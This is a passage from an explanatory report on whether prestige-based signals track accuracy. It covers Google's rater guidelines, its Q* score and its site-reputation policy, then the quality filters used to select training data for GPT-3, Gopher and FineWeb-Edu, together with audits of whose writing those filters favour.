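Goldman's ratio shows how strong the ranking might be as evidence. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 5% of hospitals with careful websites appear on a list of top hospitals, compared with 2% of those with careless websites. The ratio for a listed hospital is then 2.5, which should raise a reader's confidence that its website is careful from 50% to 71%. Suppose also that careful sites get 95% of their claims right and careless ones 75%, and that a doctor checks ten claims picked at random. If all ten are right, the ratio is about 10.6, which should raise confidence from 50% to 91%. The spot check is stronger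 evidence, but it requires a doctor's time, while the ranking takes seconds to look up.

### Where accuracy is the evidence

The manual also gives accuracy a large role, and in places puts it above a source's standing. Google warns raters that harmful pages can look official, expert or authoritative, and tells them to check pages on government and university websites as they would any others. A page with harmfully misleading information should get the Lowest rating regardless of its source. Google's examples include a false election date and claims that lemons cure cancer and that lottery tickets are a guaranteed way to save for retirement.

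Google asks raters to weigh errors by their consequences. A mistake about a celebrity's height doesn't count as harmfully misleading, although it would lower a site's score in a system like Knowledge-Based Trust, which gives every extracted fact the same weight. A page on a harmless topic can still be rated Lowest if it contains several obvious errors. One example is an article about the praying mantis that also discusses "praying mollusks", which do not exist, and states that there are no poisonous snakes. Google rates it Lowest for inaccuracy, whether a person or a program wrote it.

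On YMYL topics, raters also check whether a page agrees with well-established expert consensus. This rule is sensible for raters without medical training, who could not evaluate the trials of a cancer drug themselves. But it uses consensus as a proxy for truth, and consensus is occasionally wrong. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until they accepted in the 1990s that a bacterium causes many of them. A rater applying today's rule in 1985 would have marked down a page that correctly identified the bacterium as a cause.

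Prestige can also influence ratings through fact-checking. Under the guidelines, raters should research important claims as time allows, using high-quality and trustworthy sources. A rater who can't follow the medical evidence has to decide whose summary to believe, and will often choose a well-known institution's. So an accuracy rating may partly reflect agreement with prestigious sources.

In October 2026 Google added similar advice to its guidance for website owners. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* quotes the new text, which calls the quality of the main content one of the most critical factors in assessing a page. Under the guidance, informational pages should be factually accurate, and pages on YMYL topics should be highly accurate and match expert consensus.

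### Why Google added experience

Google added experience to E-A-T in December 2022, explaining that people sometimes most value content from someone with first-hand experience of a topic. Someone trying to fill in a tax return correctly probably wants an accountant's advice, but someone comparing tax software may learn more from a forum of people who have used it.

The change gives credit to authors who know something useful but have no credentials, such as a patient who can describe what a treatment feels like or a customer who knows whether a tent leaks. Google's current examples separate this kind of knowledge from technical advice. A forum where people discuss how they are coping with liver cancer treatment can have high E-E-A-T, but Google leaves comparing treatments and life expectancies to experts. On YMYL topics, personal accounts must also be safe and consistent with expert consensus.

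Experience is easy to fake, since a rater usually can't tell whether a reviewer owned the product. Google treats false claims of personal testing and invented credentials as deception, which earns the Lowest rating. In October 2026, it added a similar warning to its advice for site owners. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance*, Google now lists AI-generated portraits, made-up names and false credentials as examples of deceptive authorship, but doesn't explain how its automated systems would detect them.

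### How ratings reach the rankings

A rating does not change the search position of the rated page. Google tells raters this at the start of the manual and adds that people could never rate every page on the open web. John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, repeated in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports.

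Ratings affect rankings indirectly. In a blog post about the guidelines, Google describes a test in which a rater sees results from the current search engine beside those from a proposed new version and judges how helpful each set is. If raters tend to prefer pages from award-winning publishers, a version that ranks those publishers higher could do better in such tests, without anyone raising a publisher's rank by hand. Google has not published the results that would show how often this happens.

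Engineers also use ratings to build the ranking system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes from the antitrust case, Google produces most *signals*, the measurements that affect a page's rank, by running a regression on data such as page content, users' clicks and raters' labels. A regression is a statistical method that finds the curve that best relates one set of numbers to another.

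Kim mentions one common curve, the sigmoid. This S-shaped curve turns any measurement x into a value between 0 and 1:

value = 1 / (1 + e^(m − x))

The midpoint m is where the value reaches 0.5. Suppose x measures a site's standing and m is 5. A site with a standing of 3 gets 0.12, one with 7 gets 0.88 and one with 11 gets just under 1. Moving from 3 to 7 adds 0.76, while moving from 7 to 11 adds only 0.12. With a curve like this, Google could separate unknown sites from established ones without giving the most famous site much advantage over other well-known sites. The public documents do not include the real curves or midpoints.

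### Q*, the page quality score

The notes on Kim come from the US government's case against Google over its dominance in search. After the government won in 2024, the court had to decide remedies, including what data Google should share with competitors. In early 2025 two Google engineers, HJ Kim and Pandu Nayak, described the ranking system in calls with the computer scientist James Allan while Google's lawyers listened. The notes became public exhibits, with parts blacked out.

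Both engineers discussed a score called Q*, pronounced "Q star". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes it as Google's measure of a document's quality. The Department of Justice's notes on Kim equate page quality with "the notion of trustworthiness" and describe the score as still hugely important. Kim said the score is largely static and relates mostly to the site rather than the query, although the query can sometimes change it. A site that scores well therefore keeps much of its advantage from one search to the next. The public version of the notes breaks off after "Q* is about", so the fuller explanation is missing.

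PageRank is one of the inputs to the quality score. Kim described it as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source. This version requires someone or something to choose the good sources first, unlike the 1998 formula, in which the random surfer could jump to any page on the web. The notes do not list these sources or explain how Google chose them.

Nayak also outlined how signals combine. A top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of several raw signals:

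top-level signal = w₁ × ln(r₁) + w₂ × ln(r₂) + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are raw signals, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. With equal weights, a page with twice the link score and half the content score of another page would tie with it, because ln 2 and ln ½ cancel. Standing can therefore make up for weaker content, to an extent that depends on weights Google keeps secret.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the case, found that most of Google's quality signal comes from the webpage itself. This seems at odds with Kim's statement that the score relates mostly to the site, but both can be true if Google measures the pages and applies the result across the site. The parties were arguing about user data, so the finding may mean mainly that clicks contribute little. Kim did not count links as user data, which supports this reading.

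Even a score based entirely on the page might not measure accuracy, because software can detect copied text, intrusive advertising or clumsy writing without checking any claims. The exhibits do not describe a fact-checking step in Q*, though the missing passages could describe one.

Google's lawyers were resisting demands to share data, so they had a reason to stress how valuable these signals were and how easily a competitor could copy them. This is a reason to be cautious about Kim's claims that the signals are important. It is less of a reason to doubt the description of how the signals work, because the engineers were explaining that to the expert who had to understand it.

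### Why Google wanted a measure of authority

The engineers' accounts suggest that Google turned to authority because pages that lacked it were causing trouble. Kim started the page quality team 17 years earlier to work out which sources were authoritative. At the time, "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article and producing thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak similarly said that Google had judged quality partly by how many other documents linked to a page, but advertisers built large sites of useless material to catch search traffic, so engineers had to develop new signals.

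Nayak also described a case in which Google reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur". The company then changed its system so that reliable results came first. Preferring well-regarded sources presumably improved accuracy here, since historians, museums and encyclopedias agree that the Holocaust happened. These are individual cases picked by Google's own engineer, but they show the kind of error that a measure of authority is good at preventing.

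Google's Navboost signal draws on 13 months of clicks, but Nayak said the company avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users. An early signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. Because people click more on links near the top, the signal favoured those links and would have reinforced their lead. An engineer later corrected the measure for position.

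### What search marketers infer

Search engine optimisers often claim more than these documents show. A contributor to Search Engine Journal writes in *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'* that Google uses the guidelines to train machine learning models, which learn from pages that raters have evaluated. The exhibits support part of this, since Kim included raters' labels among the data behind Google's signals. They do not show that Google trains a model to predict E-E-A-T, or that Q* combines the four parts of E-E-A-T.

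The consultant behind maxvalle.it treats the manual as a guide to what Google's software tries to detect. He writes that when a client's traffic collapses after an update, he finds the problem described there nine times out of ten. This is weak evidence, because the manual covers so many faults that most websites probably have some of them, including sites whose traffic rose after the same update. A fair test would have someone look for faults in both groups without knowing which sites had gained traffic and which had lost it.

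Google stated through its search liaison account in January 2024 that bylines do not help pages rank better, as Search Engine Journal reported. This contradicts the popular advice to "improve E-E-A-T" by adding an author's name and credentials to each article. Readers may still find a byline useful.

### How accurate highly ranked pages are

Neither the manual nor the exhibits show how often the top results are right. A few researchers have checked, mostly on health questions.

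For "Googling children's health" (2010), Scullard, Peacock and Davies searched Google for answers to five questions about children's health and read the first 100 sites for each. Of the 500 sites, 39% gave the correct answer, 11% gave a wrong one and 49% did not answer. Among the sites that answered, 78% were right. Government sites were right every time, news sites were right in 55% of cases, and none of the sponsored sites gave correct advice.

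In this study, official standing predicted accuracy very well, but the standing of a news organisation predicted it poorly. "Prestige" may cover too many kinds of source to have a single relationship with accuracy. But the study is old, its five questions cannot represent health advice in general, and Google has since changed how it treats health pages.

In 2025, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada tested four search engines on 150 health questions with known answers. They report in "Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions" that the engines led to the correct answer for 50–70% of the questions. Many of the failures came from pages that didn't answer the question at all. In an earlier version of the paper, they also noted that the quality of the pages that might answer a question did not decline further down the ranked lists.

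If the first page is no more accurate than the fifteenth, the ranking does not select for accuracy among the leading results. Range restriction could explain this, since the ranking may have removed most of the dangerous pages before the comparison began. To find out, researchers would need to check pages ranked in the hundreds or pages that Google hardly ever shows.

Search results may be worse for commercial queries. "Is Google Getting Worse?" (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review queries for a year on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Only a small share of product reviews on the web use affiliate links, which pay the site when a reader buys something, but most of the search results did. The study measured optimisation and style, not accuracy, so its results suggest a problem with incentives but don't show how often the reviews were wrong.

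### Borrowed standing

Most comparisons between famous and obscure sites are difficult because the sites differ in their writers, editing and budgets as well as in their standing. Third-party pages on well-known sites come closer to a natural experiment. A company writes a page about payday loans or discount codes and pays a newspaper to host it. If the page ranks higher there than it would on the company's own site, the newspaper's standing is probably the reason.

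In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against *site reputation abuse*, which search marketers call parasite SEO, and it widened the policy that November. In its manual, Google defines the abuse as publishing third-party content on a host site mainly because of the ranking signals the host has already earned, so that the content ranks better than it could on its own. Google's examples include a medical site with an advertising page about the "best casinos" and an educational site with a page of sponsored payday loan reviews that the outside author has also placed on other sites.

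This is good evidence that Google's rankings responded to the host's standing as well as to the page, because businesses paid for the placement and Google found the effect troublesome enough to write a rule against it. The size of the effect is unclear, since neither the policy nor the manual gives figures for how far a page rose when it moved to a new host. Some of the gain may also have been legitimate, if the newspaper improved the page or sent its own readers to it.

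Google describes a related practice, expired domain abuse, that separates a site's reputation from its content even more sharply. Someone buys a lapsed web address and fills it with unrelated material, hoping to benefit from the old site's reputation. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site. The school no longer runs the site, so any advantage the new owner gets comes only from the address.

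Under its site reputation abuse policy, Google judges a page by why the host published it, not by whether it is accurate. A page of valid coupons can break the rule if a newspaper hosts it mainly to exploit the newspaper's ranking, while an inaccurate opinion column does not, because Google exempts editorial work. The policy stops publishers from renting out their standing for this purpose but lets them keep it.

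### The publishers' complaint and the European case

Google enforces the policy partly through *manual actions*, penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Publishers objected that these penalties hit ordinary business. Sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are normal sources of income for news organisations, and a manual action could remove a news organisation from search almost overnight, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). Publishers also complained that the policy put them at a systematic disadvantage and cut their advertising income, the Austrian trade publication medianet reports in *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026).

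Google and the publishers disagree about what a publisher's standing entitles it to. Google holds that a newspaper earned its rank with its own journalism and should not lend it to a coupon company. The publishers' case is stronger when they choose their partners carefully and check what they publish, because the host's reputation is then some evidence of the page's quality, and weaker when an outside firm supplies the whole section and the newsroom never looks at it.

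In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was demoting publishers for a legitimate way of making money. The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat businesses that depend on them. Companies that breach the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided and defended the policy as protection against deceptive spam.

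Since 30 August 2026, Google's manual actions under its site reputation policy have no longer affected results for users in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). A Reuters report carried by the Express Tribune, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), presents the change as an attempt to avoid a penalty. Publishers that ask Google to reconsider a decision can now go to mediation afterwards, according to Rijo's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026). Google began emailing affected site owners only some weeks after the change took effect, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026). The Commission's case appeared to be still open in early October.

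The policy remains in force elsewhere, so a page can now rank in Berlin but be missing from the results in Boston, as Rijo observes. Researchers could use this difference to measure how borrowed standing affects accuracy. They would run the same English-language queries from both cities, then compare the accuracy of claims on pages that appear only in Berlin with that of claims on the pages that replace them in Boston. They would have to account for other differences in the results, since Google also adjusts its rankings to the searcher's location.

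## GPT-3's quality filter and the audits of what it keeps

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on web pages that a small classifier had picked out of Common Crawl. The classifier scored each page by how closely its words resembled text that OpenAI already regarded as good. It had no information about links, awards or authors, but prestige could still affect the scores through OpenAI's choice of that text. Many later developers copied the design or reacted against it. Researchers have since rebuilt the filter to test whose writing it favours and whether it favours accurate writing.

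### WebText: pages that Reddit users liked

Part of that text was collected for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted web pages that people had already vetted, because paying people to read a whole crawl would have cost too much. They used Reddit, where users post links and vote on them, and collected every outside page whose post had at least three "karma", or net upvotes. A post starts with one, so two upvotes from other users were enough.

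The resulting corpus, WebText, was about 40 gigabytes. According to *WebText Background*, in the documentation for an open imitation called OpenWebText2, WebText covered links posted up to December 2017 and left out Wikipedia, which OpenAI already had as a separate collection.

Radford and colleagues took the votes as a rough sign that users found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny", but a page can be any of these without being true. The votes favoured big publishers. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open copy of WebText and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* came first with 1.5% each, and the ten largest sources also included Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Daily Mail*. All are famous, but their reputations for accuracy differ a good deal. The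 voters were also younger and more often male than the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

### How the classifier scores a page

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3's filter in an appendix. The filter's classifier used a reference corpus of WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web as positive examples, and raw Common Crawl as negative examples.

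The software splits each page into words and counts them. A statistical method called logistic regression then gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of the reference corpus and negative if it is more typical of the raw crawl. The classifier adds up the weights of the words on a page and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the page came from the reference corpus.

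The classifier counts single words, so word order doesn't affect the score. "Smoking causes cancer, and exercise doesn't" gets the same score as "Exercise causes cancer, and smoking doesn't". The filter can respond to accuracy only indirectly, if accurate pages tend to use different words from inaccurate ones. This may well be true of obvious junk, since a page selling discounted miracle cures probably uses words that are rare in Wikipedia.

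Along with spam, the classifier's negative examples included good pages, such as a clinic's opening hours or a plumber's guide to frozen pipes. Words that are common on useful pages like these but rare in encyclopedias, books and popular links therefore count against a page.

Such classifiers can also pick up on formatting. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compared newer filters, deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from its Wikipedia examples. At least one of the two appears in 90% of articles, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the headings rather than the writing.

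### The sampling rule

Brown and colleagues did not set a fixed cut-off. For each page, the computer draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. It keeps the page if:

Pareto draw (α = 9) > 1 − score

The constant α determines how rare the large numbers are. In the version of the distribution that the team's software uses, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Substituting 1 − score for x gives:

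chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

| Score | Calculation | Chance of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01⁻⁹ | 91% |
| 0.9 | 1.1⁻⁹ | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5⁻⁹ | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9⁻⁹ | 0.3% |

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the reference corpus. They set α to 9 to match the classifier's scores on WebText.

Low-scoring pages can still make up a fair share of the kept pages because there are so many of them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pages score 0.99 and the other 9,900 score 0.1. The rule keeps about 91 of the first group and 31 of the second, so a quarter of the kept pages are low-scoring. Common knowledge therefore survives the filter better than rare knowledge. A fact that appears on 1,000 pages with a score of 0.1 has a better than 95% chance of surviving on at least one of them, but a fact that appears on only one such page has a 0.3% chance.

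Filtering cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original. Removing duplicates accounted for a small part of the cut. The same rule can keep much more text with a different classifier. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open training corpus, trained its classifier on a successor to WebText and found that α = 9 would keep 6% of pages. It used α = 3, which kept 24%, because that produced the amount of text needed.

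### How often GPT-3 read each source

In training, Brown and colleagues drew more often on the collections that they considered better:

| Collection | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (expanded WebText) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

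A token is a word or part of a word. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages. The team repeated the second book collection no more than the crawl, so it did not favour every collection of books.

Reddit's votes affected most of this mixture. WebText2 made up 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training, and WebText was also part of the training data for the filter that selected the Common Crawl pages.

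The effects of the filter and the mixture weights multiply. A page with a score of 0.1 had a 0.3% chance of passing the filter and, if it passed, a 44% chance of being used in training. On average, GPT-3 was trained on a given Wikipedia article about 2,500 times as often as on a given page with that score. Whether this made the model more accurate depends partly on how accurate Wikipedia is compared with other pages on the same subjects.

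### Why developers filter

Developers have good reasons not to train on the raw crawl. Gururangan and colleagues point out that much of it is repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies, along with computer code, pornography and hate speech. Brown and colleagues found that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be worse than curated collections. They also report that their weighting lowered the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on several kinds of writing outside the training data. This suggests that the filter helped GPT-3 predict prose, but a model can also have a low loss on text that is fluent and false.

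Filtering training text too strictly can make a language model less accurate. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, applied GPT-3's sampling rule at six strengths and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each. Average accuracy on 13 tests, such as science questions and reading comprehension, rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The strictest setting discarded 93% of pages, less than the roughly 98.7% that OpenAI discarded for GPT-3. Gao does not expect the best setting to carry over to other classifiers, so this result does not prove that OpenAI filtered too much.

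Gao suspects Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people select hard on it. Mild filtering removes obvious junk, but strict filtering leaves the pages that look most like WebText, which are not necessarily the best ones. As the filter became stricter, the share of pages resembling biomedical abstracts fell, and the models did worse on biomedical questions. The falling share is weak evidence, because the method classed pages as resembling either abstracts or WebText, so selecting for one almost had to reduce the other. The drop in test scores is better evidence. Biomedical abstracts are prestigious, and reviewers have usually checked the papers behind them, so a filter that selected for prestige in general should have kept more pages like them.

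### High school newspapers

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues tested it on US high school newspapers. Most web pages do not reveal their authors' backgrounds, but the researchers could match each school to official data about it and its neighbourhood. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools. All the schools used the same website template, so the collection probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no site, and the richest, which may build their own.

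OpenAI had not released its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica from the published description. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia, an open copy of WebText and a large book collection as positive examples, and a 2019 crawl as negative ones. The replica correctly distinguished new reference text from new crawl text 91.7% of the time.

Topic and style had large effects on the scores. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about food scored 35 points lower (out of 100) than those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election, and 25 points lower than those about sport. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

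The next step was to average the scores for each newspaper and run a regression on the 968 schools with suitable data. This estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| All of the county's people live in rural areas, rather than none | −6.9 points |
| All local adults have degrees, rather than none | +5.9 points |
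| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1.0 point |
| The school has twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| The school is public rather than private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest for realistic differences, but advantages tend to occur together. The regression predicts a gap of about 10 points between two hypothetical public schools. The first has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The second has 500 students and is in a county that is 60% rural, where homes cost $200,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article that scores 0.4 is 1.7 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.3, although both chances are below 2%.

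Together, the regression's features account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14). The data also makes it hard to tell which feature matters, because wealth, urban location, education and Democratic voting are too closely correlated. When Gururangan and colleagues added the schools' racial make-up, home values lost their statistical significance. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, home values and rural location both lost significance.

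The audit shows that the filter gives higher scores to writing from better-off places. It does not directly show that the filter favours prestige, because it did not measure how well regarded each newspaper was. It also did not check the articles for mistakes. A student paper with a trained adviser and a large staff may make fewer errors, in which case some of its advantage would be deserved.

### Reliable and unreliable news

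Gururangan and colleagues also tested the filter against accuracy more directly. They used factual reliability ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, compiled in 2018 by Baly and colleagues. They scored about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high and 7,700 from outlets rated low. If the filter selected for accuracy, articles from the high-rated outlets should have scored higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Many articles from unreliable outlets got high scores.

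Because the sample was large, the non-significant result indicates that the two groups' scores differed little. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the groups at the cut-off that best separates their scores. With 17,600 articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of only about 2 percentage points at that cut-off. A filter that let through 50% of the articles from reliable outlets would therefore have let through between 48% and 52% of those from unreliable ones, leaving the balance between them almost unchanged.

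This result has limits because the filter was a replica of OpenAI's. It used different books and an imitation of WebText, and it counted pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones. These differences probably matter little, since nothing in OpenAI's version would have made it better at checking facts.

The labels are a more serious weakness because they apply to whole outlets and depend on one rating site's judgement. An outlet that publishes conspiracy theories may also carry accurate football scores and news agency reports, which would make the two groups of articles more alike than their labels suggest. Articles from one outlet also tend to share a style, so a different selection of outlets might have produced a larger gap in either direction.

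The test also covers only news. The replica scored general news well above student journalism, and unreliable outlets can imitate the style of reliable ones. The filter could still raise the average accuracy of a whole crawl by removing spam, which a test on such a narrow range of text would not show. Testing this would require checking claims on a random sample of Common Crawl pages and comparing the pages the filter kept with those it dropped.

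### Exam essays and prizewinning books

The filter's scores also had little relation to human judgments of writing. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Its scores correlated at 0.12 with the examiners' marks, so each accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the other. The essay question affected the filter's scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that prompts people to write about their own experiences.

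Books that have won a Pulitzer Prize provide a direct test of prestige, without demographic data as a proxy. Prizewinning poetry and plays scored lower than prizewinning fiction and nonfiction, and lower even than fan fiction. Some of the prizewinners came from the same book collection as the replica's positive examples, which should have raised their scores, if anything.

The filter therefore favors text that resembles its reference corpus in subject and prose style, and prestige matters only to the extent that the developers chose that corpus for its standing. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any such choice implies a view about whose language is good, and that developers should explain and document their choice.

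### Changing the reference corpus

If the reference corpus matters this much, filters built on different ones should favour different people. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AboutMe* on 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries from these pages. They then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four that check whether a page is in English.

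Four of the quality filters used the same kind of classifier and the same negative examples, and differed only in their reference corpus. One copied GPT-3's mixture. Another used only pages that Reddit users had linked to, as *The Pile* did, and a third used only Wikipedia articles.

The remaining one used pages that Wikipedia cites as references. For Meta's first LLaMA model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell cited pages from random ones and discarded every page that it did not classify as a reference. Pages that passed this filter made up 67% of LLaMA's training mixture. A Wikipedia citation seems closer to a judgement of reliability than an upvote is, because an editor chose the page to support a statement. But a page can pass the filter by resembling cited pages, even if no editor has cited it.

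Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated all occupations alike, every percentage in this table would be about 10%:

| Reference corpus | Kept most often by the strict filter | Removed most often by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mixture | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
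| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

Topic explains much of this. Reddit users like games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on music, film and science. Home inspectors' pages do badly with all four filters, probably because they read like those of other local businesses. Yet someone about to buy a house with a damp cellar may learn more from a home inspector's page than from a game designer's.

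Specialist vocabulary might be a sign of real knowledge. Pages that used more of their author's occupational terms tended to score higher if a filter already favoured that occupation. In the least favoured occupations, such terms made no difference or lowered the score.

Lucy and colleagues also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher on all four classifiers, but the correlations were small, from 0.17 for the Wikipedia citation filter to 0.23 for the Wikipedia filter. Even at 0.23, prestige accounts for only about 5% of the variation in occupations' average scores, and individual pages vary more than those averages do. Salary had no significant relationship with scores from any of the four classifiers.

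Other results go against the idea that these filters favour the powerful. The strict version of the GPT-3 filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score higher because they can afford professional editors. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The gap nearly disappeared with the Wikipedia citation filter, which kept 11% of individuals' pages and 10% of organisations'. A country's wealth had no clear relationship with its scores once the researchers excluded China as an outlier.

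Several filters removed pages from Asia at high rates, mainly the English detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some detectors misclassify foreign names as foreign-language text, and some pages contain two languages, such as a company profile in Chinese and English. The quality classifiers showed much smaller regional differences after adjustment for topic and length. With GPT-3's mixture, a page from Asia scored very slightly higher than a similar page from the United States, while with Reddit links alone it scored very slightly lower.

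The AboutMe data shows that two developers can both claim to filter for "quality" and end up with text written by noticeably different groups of people. It doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the correspondents' pages contain fewer errors than the home inspectors'.

### Teams that avoided learned filters

Some developers have avoided quality classifiers because of the risk of bias. For Gopher, a 2021 language model, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind used fixed rules instead. They warned that a classifier trained on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia could favour certain demographic groups and erase some dialects. Penedo and colleagues made a similar choice in 2023 for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, and used machine learning only to identify the language of a page. According to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), two later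 models kept a classifier but let in some low-scoring pages, using a sampling rule like GPT-3's, to limit the classifier's bias.

Gopher's simple rules require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, contain at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with", and not repeat itself too much. A few others cover symbols, bullet points and unusual word lengths. None of these rules requires the developers to decide which publications are examples of good writing.

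These rules still affect some groups more than others. In the AboutMe data, they removed 19% of pages from law sites and 47% from women's fashion sites. They removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers', mostly because a page of photographs and prices has few words. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between removal and occupational prestige, but pages by people in better-paid occupations were more likely to pass (a correlation of 0.21). The rules do not test accuracy, so a long, fluent article recommending drinking bleach to cure malaria would pass all of them.

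## Educational-value classifiers: FineWeb-Edu and its successors

An *educational-value classifier* scores a web page for its usefulness in teaching, whereas earlier classifiers scored it by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books or popular links. It learns from scores that a large language model gives to sample pages, so developers no longer have to choose a set of admired publications. Guilherme Penedo, who had avoided quality classifiers when building RefinedWeb, used one a year later at Hugging Face to build the FineWeb-Edu corpus. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on exam-style tests, and several later corpora use the same method or a similar one.

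### Building FineWeb-Edu

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, began with FineWeb, their cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They filtered it in three steps:

1. Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, read 460,000 random pages from one snapshot and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A much smaller model learned to predict those scores from 410,000 of the pages. The other 50,000 served as a test.
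3. The small model scored every page in FineWeb, and the developers dropped each page whose score rounded to less than 3.

Using the small model saves money. Scoring the whole collection with it still took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia's high-end processors, and running the 70-billion-parameter model on every page would have cost far more.

The small model uses an embedding model with 110 million parameters to turn the page into a list of numbers that represent its content, and a linear regression then computes the score as a sum of those numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight. The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens, so the classifier scores a long article on roughly its first 400 words. A long article that opens with a clear account of how vaccines work and ends with a false claim about their dangers would still score well.

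### The scoring prompt

The prompt asks Llama 3 whether a page could be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Llama 3 awards up to five points, one for each criterion that the page meets:

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some material that bears on education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or badly written |
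| Third | A coherent page that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| Fourth | A clear, highly relevant page, like a textbook chapter, that is not too advanced for grade school |
| Fifth | An outstanding page for these levels, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex or off-topic |

The criteria do not include factual correctness, so a clear and orderly chapter that explains a mistaken theory could in principle earn all five points. Llama 3 may still mark down errors that it detects, because the third point requires a page to be "appropriate for educational use" and the model has learned a good deal of school science. But the prompt contains no instruction to look for errors. Researchers could measure how much errors lower the score by adding mistakes to good pages and rescoring them.

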